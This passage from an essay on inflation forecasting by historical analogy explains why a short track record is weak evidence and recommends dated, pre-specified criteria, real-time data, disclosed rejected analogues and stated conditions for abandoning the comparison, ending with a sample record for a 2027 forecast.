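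Even a perfect record would take a long time to become strong evidence. If q were exactly 60 percent, five successes in a row would happen by luck 8 percent of the time. It takes six to bring that below the usual 5 percent standard, and the United States had only six high-inflation episodes between 1945 and 2020. Forecasters can collect cases faster by including other countries, although countries hit by the same oil shock are not independent cases.

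Writing down the criteria before looking at the candidates prevents most of the problems described so far. The record should be dated and specify the alignment, window, price index, scale and forecast horizon. If Stevanović had published such a record in May 2021, nobody would need to ask why he used February 1978. A researcher who arrives after the event can't produce one, but can apply a single rule to every episode. That rule could be "start in the first month when inflation passes 5 percent", but not "start twelve months before the peak", which requires knowing when the peak will come.

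The next requirement is to use data as published at the forecast date, which excludes later revisions and indices that did not yet exist. A forecaster can check each signal by looking up when it was first published, which takes a few minutes for the supply-chain index.

Publishing the rejected analogues, with the forecast each one implies, lets readers see how much depended on the choice. In July 2021, the White House economists listed six episodes and gave a reason for setting aside five of them, but they did not say what inflation each episode would have implied. Readers therefore could not tell how far apart the forecasts were, or later check all six against actual inflation instead of only the one the economists preferred.

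Finally, the forecaster should name in advance what would end the comparison. For someone who, in December 2026, wants to use the second oil shock of the 1970s as a guide to 2027, a complete record could be quite short:

- **Forecast:** twelve-month consumer price inflation peaks in April 2027, well above its September 2026 rate of 3.7 percent.
- **Alignment:** the loss of Iranian oil in January 1979 corresponds to the outbreak of war in February 2026, a lag of 565 months.
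- **Reason:** expensive oil spreads into wages and other prices because monetary policy is too loose to stop it.
- **Rejected analogues:** the oil shocks of 1990 and 2022, each with the inflation rate it would imply for April 2027.
- **End of the comparison:** inflation in April 2027 is no higher than 3.7 percent, or wages are still rising more slowly than prices.

The condition on wages tests the reason for choosing the analogue separately from the forecast. If another pipeline attack pushed inflation up in the spring while wages still lagged, the forecast might come true, but the forecaster would have to give up the analogue.
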